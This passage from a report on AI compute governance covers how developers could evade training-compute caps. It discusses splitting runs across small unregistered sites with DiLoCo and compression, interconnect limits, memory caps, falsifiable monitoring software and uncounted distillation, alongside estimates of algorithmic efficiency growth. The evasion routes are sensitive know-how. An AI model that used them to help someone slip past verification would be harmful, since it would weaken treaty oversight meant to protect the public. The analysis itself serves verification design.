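All these checks measure physical operations or the type of work, not algorithmic efficiency. Two runs with identical invoices, power draw and meter readings can therefore produce models of very different capability.

If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, as estimated earlier, it rises by a factor of 1.7 in about seven months. In that time, an honest developer with a perfectly accurate meter gains as much effective compute as was hidden with the worst workload in the V100 experiment.

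Training transcripts come closest to revealing the difference, because they contain the training method. An inspector who could read one might recognise a new technique, but would still have to train comparison models with the old method, or test the finished model's abilities, to measure how much the technique helped. Shavit's system, however, aims to keep developers' models, data and training settings confidential, since few companies or governments would agree to show a rival how they train their best models.

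## Training across linked and distant clusters

Monitoring a data centre can reveal what its own chips did, but not the whole of a training run spread over several data centres. This used to be a minor problem, because chips training the same model exchange so much data that developers kept them close together. Newer training methods need hundreds or even thousands of times less traffic, so rules based on the size of a single cluster have become easier to evade.

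### What the chips exchange

In a large run, developers usually train many copies of the model at once, each on its own group of chips and its own share of the text. After each batch, every group computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter showing how that parameter should change. The groups average their gradients and apply the same correction, so the copies stay identical.

A gradient is as long as the model itself, which makes this exchange very slow over an ordinary connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works through the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model with 671 billion parameters. If each group sends and receives one 32-bit number per parameter at 60 million bits per second, a typical home upload speed, one exchange takes

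2 × (6.71 × 10^11) × 32 / (6 × 10^7) ≈ 7.2 × 10^5 seconds,

or about eight days. The model needed about 235,000 updates, so the exchanges alone would take more than 5,000 years. Data centres avoid this with links that are thousands of times faster.

### How DiLoCo works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed letting each cluster train alone for a while and exchange results only occasionally. The name stands for "distributed low-communication". All clusters start from the same model, θ_old, and each takes H training steps on its own text. Cluster m ends up with a slightly different model, θ_m, and reports the difference:

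Δ_m = θ_old − θ_m

The clusters then average these differences and use the result to update the shared model. In the simplest form of this outer update,

θ_new = θ_old − α × (Δ_1 + … + Δ_M) / M,

where M is the number of clusters and α sets the size of the update. Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and two clusters move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08, so with α = 1 both clusters continue from 0.92. DiLoCo also carries over part of the previous outer updates, a technique known as momentum. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, this works much better than plain averaging.

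Douillard and colleagues matched the performance of ordinary training across eight clusters with 500 times less communication. Exchanging updates every 500 steps would cut the communication time in the DeepSeek-V3 example from more than 5,000 years to about 11 years.

That is still too long, so developers also compress the updates. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a method that sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values. Each takes 2 bits for the value and 12 for its position, so the average is

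64 × 14 / 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per parameter

instead of 32, a reduction of about 146 times. Each cluster keeps a record of what it left out and adds most of it to later updates. With both techniques, all the exchanges in the DeepSeek-V3 example would take about 27 days. Nobody has shown that 500 local steps and such strong compression work together in a model of that size, though. Lidin and colleagues used only 30 local steps, which would bring the total to about 15 months.

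Google's later variants remove other bottlenecks. Streaming DiLoCo sends the model in pieces while training continues, which lowers peak traffic. Decoupled DiLoCo also lets clusters run at different speeds, so one that fails or falls behind doesn't hold up the rest. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 billion bits per second, which existing connections between data centres can provide. In a separate comparison, models trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% for conventional training.

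Decoupled DiLoCo can also combine different generations of chips in one run, so a developer could supplement registered chips with older ones that a registry misses.

### The largest runs so far

Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Participants could join and leave freely, and each was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. In March 2026 Lidin and colleagues called the training run the largest of its kind. The run used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 0.5% of a 10^26 FLOP cap.

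On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as many tokens. Covenant-72B did worse than LLaMA-2-70B on several other tests. These results show that the method can produce a competent model, but not how much distance affected performance, because the two models also differed in their data and training settings.

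*Agora* (2026) describes a run in which Pluralis Research trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model in 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. The parameter formula gives about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, much less than Covenant-72B used. But each machine held only one part of the model, so participants did not need enough memory for a complete copy.

Leading companies also train models across several data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples. It distinguishes this from community projects because a company coordinates all its own sites and can pay for fast private lines. A verifier would find one responsible owner much easier to deal with than hundreds of volunteers.

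### How much efficiency is lost

When clusters train separately, their models drift apart, and an average of several good models may be worse than any of them. Epoch AI estimates that going from one cluster to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, the loss factor for M clusters is

1.5^(log_8 M),

which is 2.25 for 64 clusters and about 6 for 10,000. This is a simple extrapolation from small experiments, and the loss seems to shrink as models get larger.

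A determined developer could still cheat by splitting training across sites, even with a moderate loss of efficiency. At 40% utilisation in a 16-bit format, one site needs about 8,000 H100s to reach 10^26 FLOP in a year. Eight sites with 1,500 H100s each could train an equally good model in the same time, and each would draw about 1.5 megawatts, well below the size that satellites can reliably detect. But the eight sites would perform 1.5 × 10^26 operations in total, so the developer would need 50% more chips and would exceed a cap on physical operations sooner.

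*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses a simulator to estimate these losses for very small sites, each with at most 16 H100-equivalents and an ordinary internet connection. The 16-H100 limit comes from a draft treaty that would require larger clusters to register. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

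| Threshold in the simulation | Hardware cost | Operations the chips perform | Operations one site would need for an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | $31 million | 2.7 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 FLOP | $3.8 billion | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The last two columns follow from the efficiency figures in the simulation. At the higher threshold, the chips perform about twelve times as many operations as a single site would need. This is partly because a small site doesn't have enough memory to hold a large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on far more text than is efficient.

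Rahman allows these runs to last about two years, far longer than today's. A long run makes sense only if a later one with better hardware, better software and more money would not overtake it. The longest sensible duration is

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I),

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At current rates T is about four and a half months. Under a treaty that slowed all three, Rahman calculates 740 days. A cap that succeeds in slowing progress would thus also give cheats more time. According to Rahman, even six-month runs would exceed the thresholds by wide margins.

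The simulation is most uncertain for the largest runs. It extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of a model to runs with up to 250 times more copies. It also assumes that the developer has enough good text and that all sites finish their work on time. Still, the claim that small sites can jointly pass 10^25 FLOP doesn't depend on the exact efficiency figures, because more chips could make up for even a large error.

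### How far the method could scale

Epoch AI found that compute in decentralised projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, mainly because volunteers are unlikely to gather enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date, reached a speed that would give about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A network with as much money behind it as Bitcoin could reach about 3 × 10^27, enough for a frontier run at the end of 2025.

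A large company could build fast private connections instead of using DiLoCo. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across 23 American sites, joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. The sites would exchange full gradients after every batch, which would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Each site would draw hundreds of megawatts, so inspectors would almost certainly find it. They would then only need to establish that the sites were working together.

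### Huawei's CloudMatrix

Developers can also link weaker chips within one building. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 combines 384 of its Ascend 910C processors into one system. Rahman lists its 16-bit speed as 230 × 10^15 FLOP/s, equal to about 233 H100s. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 reaches 162 × 10^15 FLOP/s with only 72 chips. Each Huawei chip is only about a quarter as fast as one of Nvidia's, but Huawei's system is about 40% faster overall and has more than three times the memory.

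A rule that judges chips one at a time could underestimate such a system, but a full count would already include all 384 chips at their rated speed. Running nonstop for a year, the chips could perform at most 7.3 × 10^24 16-bit operations, whether or not they are connected.

The links determine how much of the chips' speed a developer can use for a large model. Suppose the chips would reach 15% utilisation with slow links and 40% with fast ones. The faster links would raise the compute in a year from 1.1 × 10^24 to 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. For the developer, that is like more than doubling the number of chips, but both figures are below the ceiling that the inspector has already calculated.

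### Counting linked sites as one

A verifier who adds up all the chips a developer uses, whether across distant clusters or several cloud accounts, has a safe ceiling on the developer's training compute without knowing how the chips are connected. The American rule on remote access partly does this by counting digitally linked data centres together. But low-communication training needs only an ordinary internet connection, which nearly every data centre has, so a link between sites is no longer a useful test. It would be safer to count sites together if they have the same owner or user, or work on the same model.

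Community projects don't fit this approach well, because the machines belong to many people. A treaty could hold the coordinator responsible for the total compute. Kryś and colleagues point out that some projects want to run without a coordinator, although none had fully managed it by mid-2025.

Inspectors could also look for data exchanges between sites, but these are easy to miss. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet-based run, the machines synchronised only about once every 38 minutes. Rahman rates traffic monitoring by internet providers as having very little effect, because most traffic is encrypted and each site's share can fit within an average American household connection. Tracking chips looks more promising. Distributed training wastes compute, so a developer evading the limits needs more hardware and staff, which makes detection through a chip registry or a whistleblower more likely.

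### Capping memory in unmonitored clusters

Most proposals exempt small clusters from monitoring and define "small" by speed alone. Rahman shows that a cluster can stay under the speed limit and still hold a large model if it is built from certain older chips, which have a lot of memory for their speed.

Rahman therefore recommends that clusters register if they exceed 16 H100s in either speed or memory. The memory limit would be 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory attached to AI chips. This would shrink the largest model that fits into one unregistered site from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. To reach the same quality, the developer would need roughly five times as many sites, and a model at the 10^25 FLOP level would cost about 50% more.

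An extra 50% would not deter a government and might not deter a rich company. The larger number of sites probably matters more, because each needs equipment, electricity and people who might talk. The limit would put little burden on others, since ordinary workstations and older eight-chip servers fall below it, but a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, which have up to 192 gigabytes of memory each, exceeds it.

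A memory cap also can't set a firm limit on model size, because developers can split one model across several sites, as Pluralis did. Splitting currently reduces efficiency, and Rahman's figures depend partly on the size of that reduction. If a memory cap proves insufficient, *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests lowering the maximum size of unmonitored clusters, but this would make compute tracking harder and more intrusive.

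### Limiting traffic between groups of chips

Owners of large declared data centres may have promised to use their chips only for inference, and an interconnect limit could help enforce that promise. The limit would let chips within a small group communicate freely but cap the data passing between groups. This would barely affect inference, because separate copies of a finished model can answer customers without exchanging data.

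Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate that in ordinary training of DeepSeek-R1, which also has 671 billion parameters, each group would exchange about 270 gigabytes per second. A group of 72 chips answering questions would need about 1.4 megabytes per second, nearly 200,000 times less.

They then tested the idea in a project supervised by a member of MIRI's technical governance team. The test was small, using two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each.

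| Workload | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 gigabytes per second |
| DiLoCo, exchanging updates every 500 steps | Occasional peaks of 150 to 200 megabytes per second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 0.7 megabytes per second |
| Generating text | About 0.01 megabytes per second |

An alarm set at 1 megabyte per second flagged both kinds of training but not the inference. DiLoCo reduced the total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its peaks still exceeded the limit. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeded it, so a real scheme would need an exception for that.

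This is a useful first result, but the DiLoCo test was easy because Sarbakysh and Moskvin used a basic version, apparently without the compression in Covenant-72B. If 500 local steps and that compression worked together on DeepSeek-R1, average traffic would fall from 270 gigabytes per second to about 7 megabytes per second, only five times what inference needs. A limit would then need to be much more precise, and some honest customers might exceed it.

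The monitoring software also ran on machines that the inspected company would control, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that an owner could easily falsify the software's reports. A treaty would need the limit built into network equipment that the owner can't alter.

### Software locks on exported chips

In 2026 a US proposal applied a similar idea to exports. Software would stop the chips from being linked, which would address the CloudMatrix problem because a buyer could not join several small shipments into one powerful system. The lock would reduce the chips' usable capacity but not their rated speed, so inspectors would still have to count them.

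How well this would work depends on who controls the software. If the owner can replace it, the lock has the same weakness as the monitor in the MIRI project. Researchers have proposed a stronger version, called a fixed set, in which the hardware allows fast communication only within an approved group of chips. Rahman notes that current chips lack this mechanism and that it can be added later only to chips that already have suitable firmware.

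Rahman also expects a fixed set to block the communication that DiLoCo needs. That seems too optimistic if the lock restricts only fast connections, because DiLoCo was designed to work over slow ones. To stop distributed training, the lock would also have to control the data that leaves the set through an ordinary network port.

### Reinforcement learning

Interconnect limits may slow pre-training more than reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored answers. Most of the work in reinforcement learning is inference, which different groups of chips can do separately. They only have to send back text and scores, which are tiny compared with gradients.

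Kryś and colleagues say a model may do 1,000 rounds of generation for each update to its weights. The INTELLECT-2 run used more than 800 machines to improve a 32-billion-parameter model. According to Epoch AI, the machines generating answers used about four times as much compute as those doing the training. The two figures measure different things, but in both cases most of the work needs little communication.

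However, the chips that generate answers need fairly recent weights. They can use a version that is a few updates old, but not the original model for the whole run. Sending 671 billion parameters at 8 bits each over a connection limited to 1 megabyte per second would take almost eight days. A developer could still train this way, but only slowly, unless it used a smaller model or compressed the changes to the weights.

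Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test their mechanism against reinforcement learning and say it may not be effective there. Its effectiveness would depend largely on the exception for loading models, because a company that could load new weights whenever it liked could use that exception to update a model in training. They suggest passing the weights through a server that the verifier trusts. That server could also record how often the weights change, since a company that is only serving customers has little reason to replace them every few hours.

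## How fast algorithmic efficiency lowers the compute a capability needs

A verifier who adds up a developer's chips across sites and cloud accounts can limit how many operations the developer performs. But as training methods improve, a given capability takes fewer operations every year. Published estimates of the yearly reduction range from about 2.5-fold to 60-fold. Even at the slowest rate, a fixed cap would allow about ten times as much effective compute after two and a half years.

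### Where the gains come from

The largest single gain of the past fifteen years came from a new architecture, the way a model arranges its calculations. Until 2017, many leading language models were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a text one token at a time. Nearly all developers now use transformers, which can process all the tokens of a passage together during training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) attributes 72% (on a logarithmic scale) of the efficiency gains it could account for up to 2023 to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Based on earlier studies, it credits mixture-of-experts designs with about another factor of two.

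Smaller gains come from details such as the optimiser, the rule for how far to adjust each parameter after an error. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without several such innovations and found that most saved less than half the compute.

Developers can also divide the same compute differently between model size and data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's researchers found while building Chinchilla that data should grow as fast as model size.

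Better data may matter more than any change to the model. In 2019 the open dataset OpenWebText held about 9 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Newer datasets are far larger, and their makers use trained classifiers to select the text most likely to improve a model. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) credits data with most of the gains since 2019, but calls it naive to conclude that work on the models mattered much less. Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* also favours data as the explanation. It notes that DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so a tenfold gain each year would add up to about a million-fold, which the differences between the two designs can hardly explain. However, Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within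 a factor of three of one another in efficiency.

### Why hardware checks miss them

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, and later trains one with 200 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens. By the parameter formula, both runs take

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

The second model should be more capable because it is trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. But inspectors would find the same chips, intact seals and nearly the same electricity use in both cases.

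Other improvements are just as hard to see from outside. Developers can filter data on ordinary computers months before the training run begins, and switching to a better optimiser may take only a few lines of code.

### Measuring the rate

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024), as summarised in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). Across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the pre-training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which most people round to 3.

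This estimate rests on the false assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could distort the result considerably. The Epoch AI essayist, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, concedes that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower and calls the criticism potentially devastating. A later analysis with updated data kept the central estimate of 3 times a year but widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64.

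Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around another problem, which is that models soon reach the top score on any one test. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. Each model gets a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50%. They then related capability to training compute:

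capability = k × ln(F) + b

Here F is the training compute, k is how much capability a developer gains by adding compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

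e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The weak point in this estimate is k, which comes from only twelve models in three Llama families. A low k gives a high rate because, if extra compute adds little capability, better methods must explain most of the progress. The estimated rate is a factor of 4 a year using the value of k from Llama 2, and 20 using the value from Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 differs, and their full range is 1 to 50.

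Their scale also shows how much progress could continue under a fixed cap. Leading models have gained about 0.55 units a year, and Ho and colleagues attribute about 0.3 of that to better methods. At 0.3 units a year, developers with no additional compute would need just under two years to gain 0.56 units, the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. This assumes that the cap doesn't slow the discovery of new methods.

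The highest estimate comes from a MIRI post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). Scher scored models released from 2023 to 2025 using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For every fifth point on the index, Scher fitted a line through the models that each reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and 57-fold, or roughly 60, on an average that gives more weight to scores with better data.

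The individual lines range from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest begins with xAI's Grok 3, which took an exceptional amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less, according to outside estimates. Methods had not improved that much in a week. But when Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the weighted average fell only to 44-fold a year and the median stayed at 16-fold. Scher expects a 20-fold reduction a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

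Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, combined four existing estimates. Half the weight goes to the price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, which fell 3.2-fold a year after allowing for cheaper hardware. The other half is split equally among the 2024 estimate, a similar one for image recognition, and the part of Gundlach and colleagues' result that doesn't depend on scale. The pooled rate is 0.92 on a natural logarithmic scale, or

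e^0.92 ≈ 2.5 times a year.

Tadepalli emphasized running costs, which makes sense for estimating how fast AI researchers get cheaper to run. For training compute alone, an equally weighted average of the other three figures would be about 2 times a year. But most of that evidence predates 2024, and one of the three figures excludes the largest gains by design.

| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly reduction in compute | Range |
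|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) | 231 models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | About 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (updated) |
| Ho and colleagues | 179 models on 38 benchmarks | About 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Scher | Models with the least compute at each score, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200, around a personal estimate of 20 |
| Tadepalli | Four earlier estimates, half the weight on running costs | About 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 |
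| Epoch AI | One researcher's judgement, including post-training | About 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Several other estimates are around 3 or 4 times a year, which may make the lower estimates look firmer than they are. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three that have halving times of 6 to 8 months. One is for training compute, another is for the cost of running models, and the third is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Their agreement is weak confirmation because they don't measure the same thing.

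### Catching up and moving ahead

Much of the disagreement about how fast algorithms improve arises because people are measuring two different kinds of progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached. Frontier progress is the extra capability that the most advanced developers get from the same compute by using better methods.

Catch-up is easier to measure than progress at the frontier because it requires only release dates, test scores and compute estimates. To measure frontier progress, researchers have to know how well an old method would have worked with far more compute than anyone gave it. They usually estimate this by extrapolating from smaller models, and values like k come from those extrapolations.

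Catch-up is likely to be faster because a follower knows the goal is achievable, may have read how the leader did it, and can train on the leader's outputs. Ho and colleagues left models distilled from stronger ones out of their main estimate because the total would omit the compute spent on the stronger model. Scher included them, arguing that developers will use existing models to train new ones whenever they can. Scher's choice seems right for a verifier worried about a capability spreading. It is less suitable for predicting what the best developer under a cap could do, because that developer has no stronger model to learn from.

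Part of the high catch-up rate may reflect a shift of work from training to inference, since newer models often reason at length before they answer. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one did better with about a tenth of the training compute, which works out to a 40-fold reduction per year. But it generated so many more tokens per answer that it cost more to run. Without the extra training in reasoning and following instructions, the two models were about equally capable.

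A critic commenting on Scher's post added that developers increasingly train for the benchmarks themselves, and that test questions leak into training data over time. Although the critic disagreed with Scher about the method, they agreed that 3-fold a year is too low for catch-up and made a similar forecast. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 after training on an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later a model could score 65 with 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold reduction. The critic predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 13-fold reduction.

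Algorithmic efficiency seems most likely to be improving by a factor of 3 to 10 a year at the frontier, and by a factor of 10 to 20 for catching up. Neither range is certain enough to state as fact in a treaty. The lower figures come mostly from years before developers invested heavily in post-training, the refinement of a model after its main training run, so they may understate the present rate.

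### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues question whether it makes sense to quote one rate for everyone. They define an innovation's gain as a function of compute. If the old method takes C operations to reach some level of performance and the new one takes

C / f(C),

then f(C) is the gain. When f is the same at every scale, a small developer benefits as much as a large one.

The experiments used Transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, both tiny by today's standards. At a modest level of performance, the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Multiplying the gains from each innovation tested separately gives 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding other researchers' estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens) brings the total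 gain to about 76-fold. The 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

Scale could explain most of the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues set a more demanding level of performance, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 to 29. They extended that trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, and got

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400.

Replacing LSTMs with early Transformers improved efficiency by a factor of 352, and Chinchilla's better balance of data and model size improved it by a further factor of 3.7. Both gains increase with compute. All the other innovations together contributed a factor of only 2.6, or about 9% a year over eleven years. The combined gain is equivalent to a factor of 2.1 a year, somewhat slower than the 2024 estimate.

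Compute for notable models has risen about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the advantage of a mixture-of-experts Transformer over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, even if nobody improves the Transformer. A developer whose compute is held fixed by a cap gets none of that increase.

A lower cap would also reduce the gain from the same discovery. The two growth rates imply that the advantage rises about 2.2-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. Suppose a future method has the same property and lets a developer capped at 10^23 FLOP match a run that previously took 10^24 FLOP, a tenfold gain. A developer capped at 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP could then match a run that previously took 10^26 FLOP, a gain of about 48-fold.

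If this pattern holds for new methods, the usual estimates overstate how fast effective compute grows for someone held under a low cap. But a verifier shouldn't rely on it. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated across several orders of magnitude, and their result is sensitive to how well LSTMs would have scaled. They ran no experiments on data selection, reasoning or reinforcement learning, which have produced much of the recent progress. Their small scales are also very small, with fitted trends that begin at about 10^16 operations, which one H100 performs in less than half a minute. Every cap under discussion, including the strictest at 10^24 FLOP, is above the level at which they calculate a gain in the thousands.

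### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

DeepSeek-V3 shows how large the differences between two real models can be. It uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The parameter formula gives

C = 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

By the same formula, training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 11.5 times as much as DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek released its model about five months after Meta's and reported results at least as good on most benchmarks. Meta's run would have far exceeded a cap of 10^25 FLOP, while DeepSeek's would have used a third of it.

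The hardware requirements differ just as much. At 40% utilisation in a 16-bit format, training Llama 3.1 405B in 100 days would take about 11,000 H100s, and training DeepSeek-V3 would take about 1,000. The first cluster would draw about 11 megawatts, just above the minimum that satellites can probably detect, and the second would draw about a tenth of that.

Comparing these two models can't establish a yearly rate. An 11.5-fold reduction in five months would be about 350-fold a year, far above even Scher's estimate. Many researchers think Llama 3.1 405B used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so part of the difference is Meta's inefficiency rather than five months of progress. Sparsity explains another part, though less than the parameter counts suggest. If all 671 billion parameters had been active, the run would have taken 6 × 10^25 FLOP, 18 times as much. But according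 to the studies that Gundlach and colleagues use, mixture-of-experts models are only about twice as compute-efficient as ordinary models of equal quality.

Later models don't automatically benefit from these gains. Covenant-72B, the 2026 model trained over the internet, was roughly comparable to Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023, yet it took more than half as much compute as that model. Even at 3-fold a year, two and a half years of progress should have cut the requirement about 16-fold. The project gave up some efficiency to train over ordinary connections, and its developers may not have had data as good as the leading companies'. A secret project could face the same difficulties.

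### How fast a cap would have to fall

Suppose the parties to a treaty want to hold effective compute at a fixed level, E*. Since effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, the cap in year t has to be

F(t) = E* / A(t).

If efficiency improves by a factor of g every year, then A(t) = g^t, and the time until the cap has to be ten times lower is

t = ln(10) / ln(g).

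The table starts from a cap of 10^26 FLOP.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cap after one year | Cap after two years | Years until the cap is ten times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 0.8 |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 0.6 |

If algorithmic efficiency improves 60-fold a year, then by the end of the second year a single server with eight H100s could reach the cap in just over 100 days. The top three rows are probably the better guide, because the best developer under a cap advances at the frontier rate. Even so, the cap falls below the current European reporting threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 1.3 years at 6-fold a year and 2.1 years at 3-fold.

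An error in the assumed rate of efficiency gains compounds each year. If a treaty lowers the cap 3-fold a year and efficiency rises 6-fold, developers at the cap will have four times the intended effective compute after two years and eight times after three. If the two rates are reversed, the cap will be four times stricter than intended after two years.

### When a smaller cluster is enough

The same arithmetic shows how long it takes for a dangerous capability to come within reach of a cluster that inspectors might miss. Take a hypothetical capability that needs 10^27 FLOP today, and a cluster of 10,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% utilisation in a 16-bit format. The cluster performs

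10^4 × (9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s) × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) × 0.40 ≈ 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP,

so the requirement has to fall by a factor of 29. That takes ln(29) / ln(g) years. A cluster of 1,000 H100s needs a further tenfold reduction.

| Yearly reduction in compute | Years until 10,000 H100s are enough | Years until 1,000 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3.7 | 6.2 |
| 3-fold | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| 6-fold | 1.9 | 3.2 |
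| 16-fold | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 60-fold | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The larger cluster draws about 10 megawatts, close to the detection floor, and the smaller one is well below it. If the owner of the 10,000 chips runs them for a year instead of 100 days, the wait at a 3-fold rate falls from 3.1 years to 1.9.

Which row applies depends on whether anyone has already built a model with the capability. If a company did so before the treaty, others know that it is possible and may be able to learn from the model's outputs, so the 16-fold and 60-fold rows should be taken seriously. If the cap came first and everyone obeyed it, nobody has used 10^27 FLOP to build such a model, so there is none to learn from. The slower rows are then more realistic, but once one developer reached the capability with fewer operations, everyone else would begin to progress at the faster pace.

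## Compute that falls outside the counted training run

A developer under a strict cap can still benefit from operations not counted towards its training run. Another company may have performed them years earlier, or the developer may perform them on its own chips before the run starts or after it ends. This mattered little when legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, because pre-training then made up 90% to 99% of a model's training compute. In a 2025 essay written with contributors to Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI argues that newer methods have made training-compute counts a steadily worse guide to capability. Most of its measurements are from 2025 or earlier, and the methods have changed quickly since.

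### Distillation

In the strict form of distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the scores that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. These scores carry more information than the single token that comes next in ordinary text, so the student can learn more per operation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the teacher's training compute. Both models were tiny by today's standards, so the 3% may not hold at the frontier. Large developers do use the method, though, and Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

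Distillation uses compute to train a teacher model, to run it, and to train a student model on its outputs. Most rules count only the student's training. Companies rarely give outsiders a teacher's full output scores, so teacher and student usually run on chips that one company owns or rents. An inspector with access to those chips would see all the work, but as separate jobs that might be a year apart, and would need the company's records to connect them.

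### Synthetic data

A student can also learn from text the teacher generates. Training on this synthetic data doesn't require access to the teacher's inner workings, so a developer can buy the data from a competitor. An inspector at the developer's data centre would then see none of the teacher's computation, and an inspector at the competitor's would see a model answering a customer.

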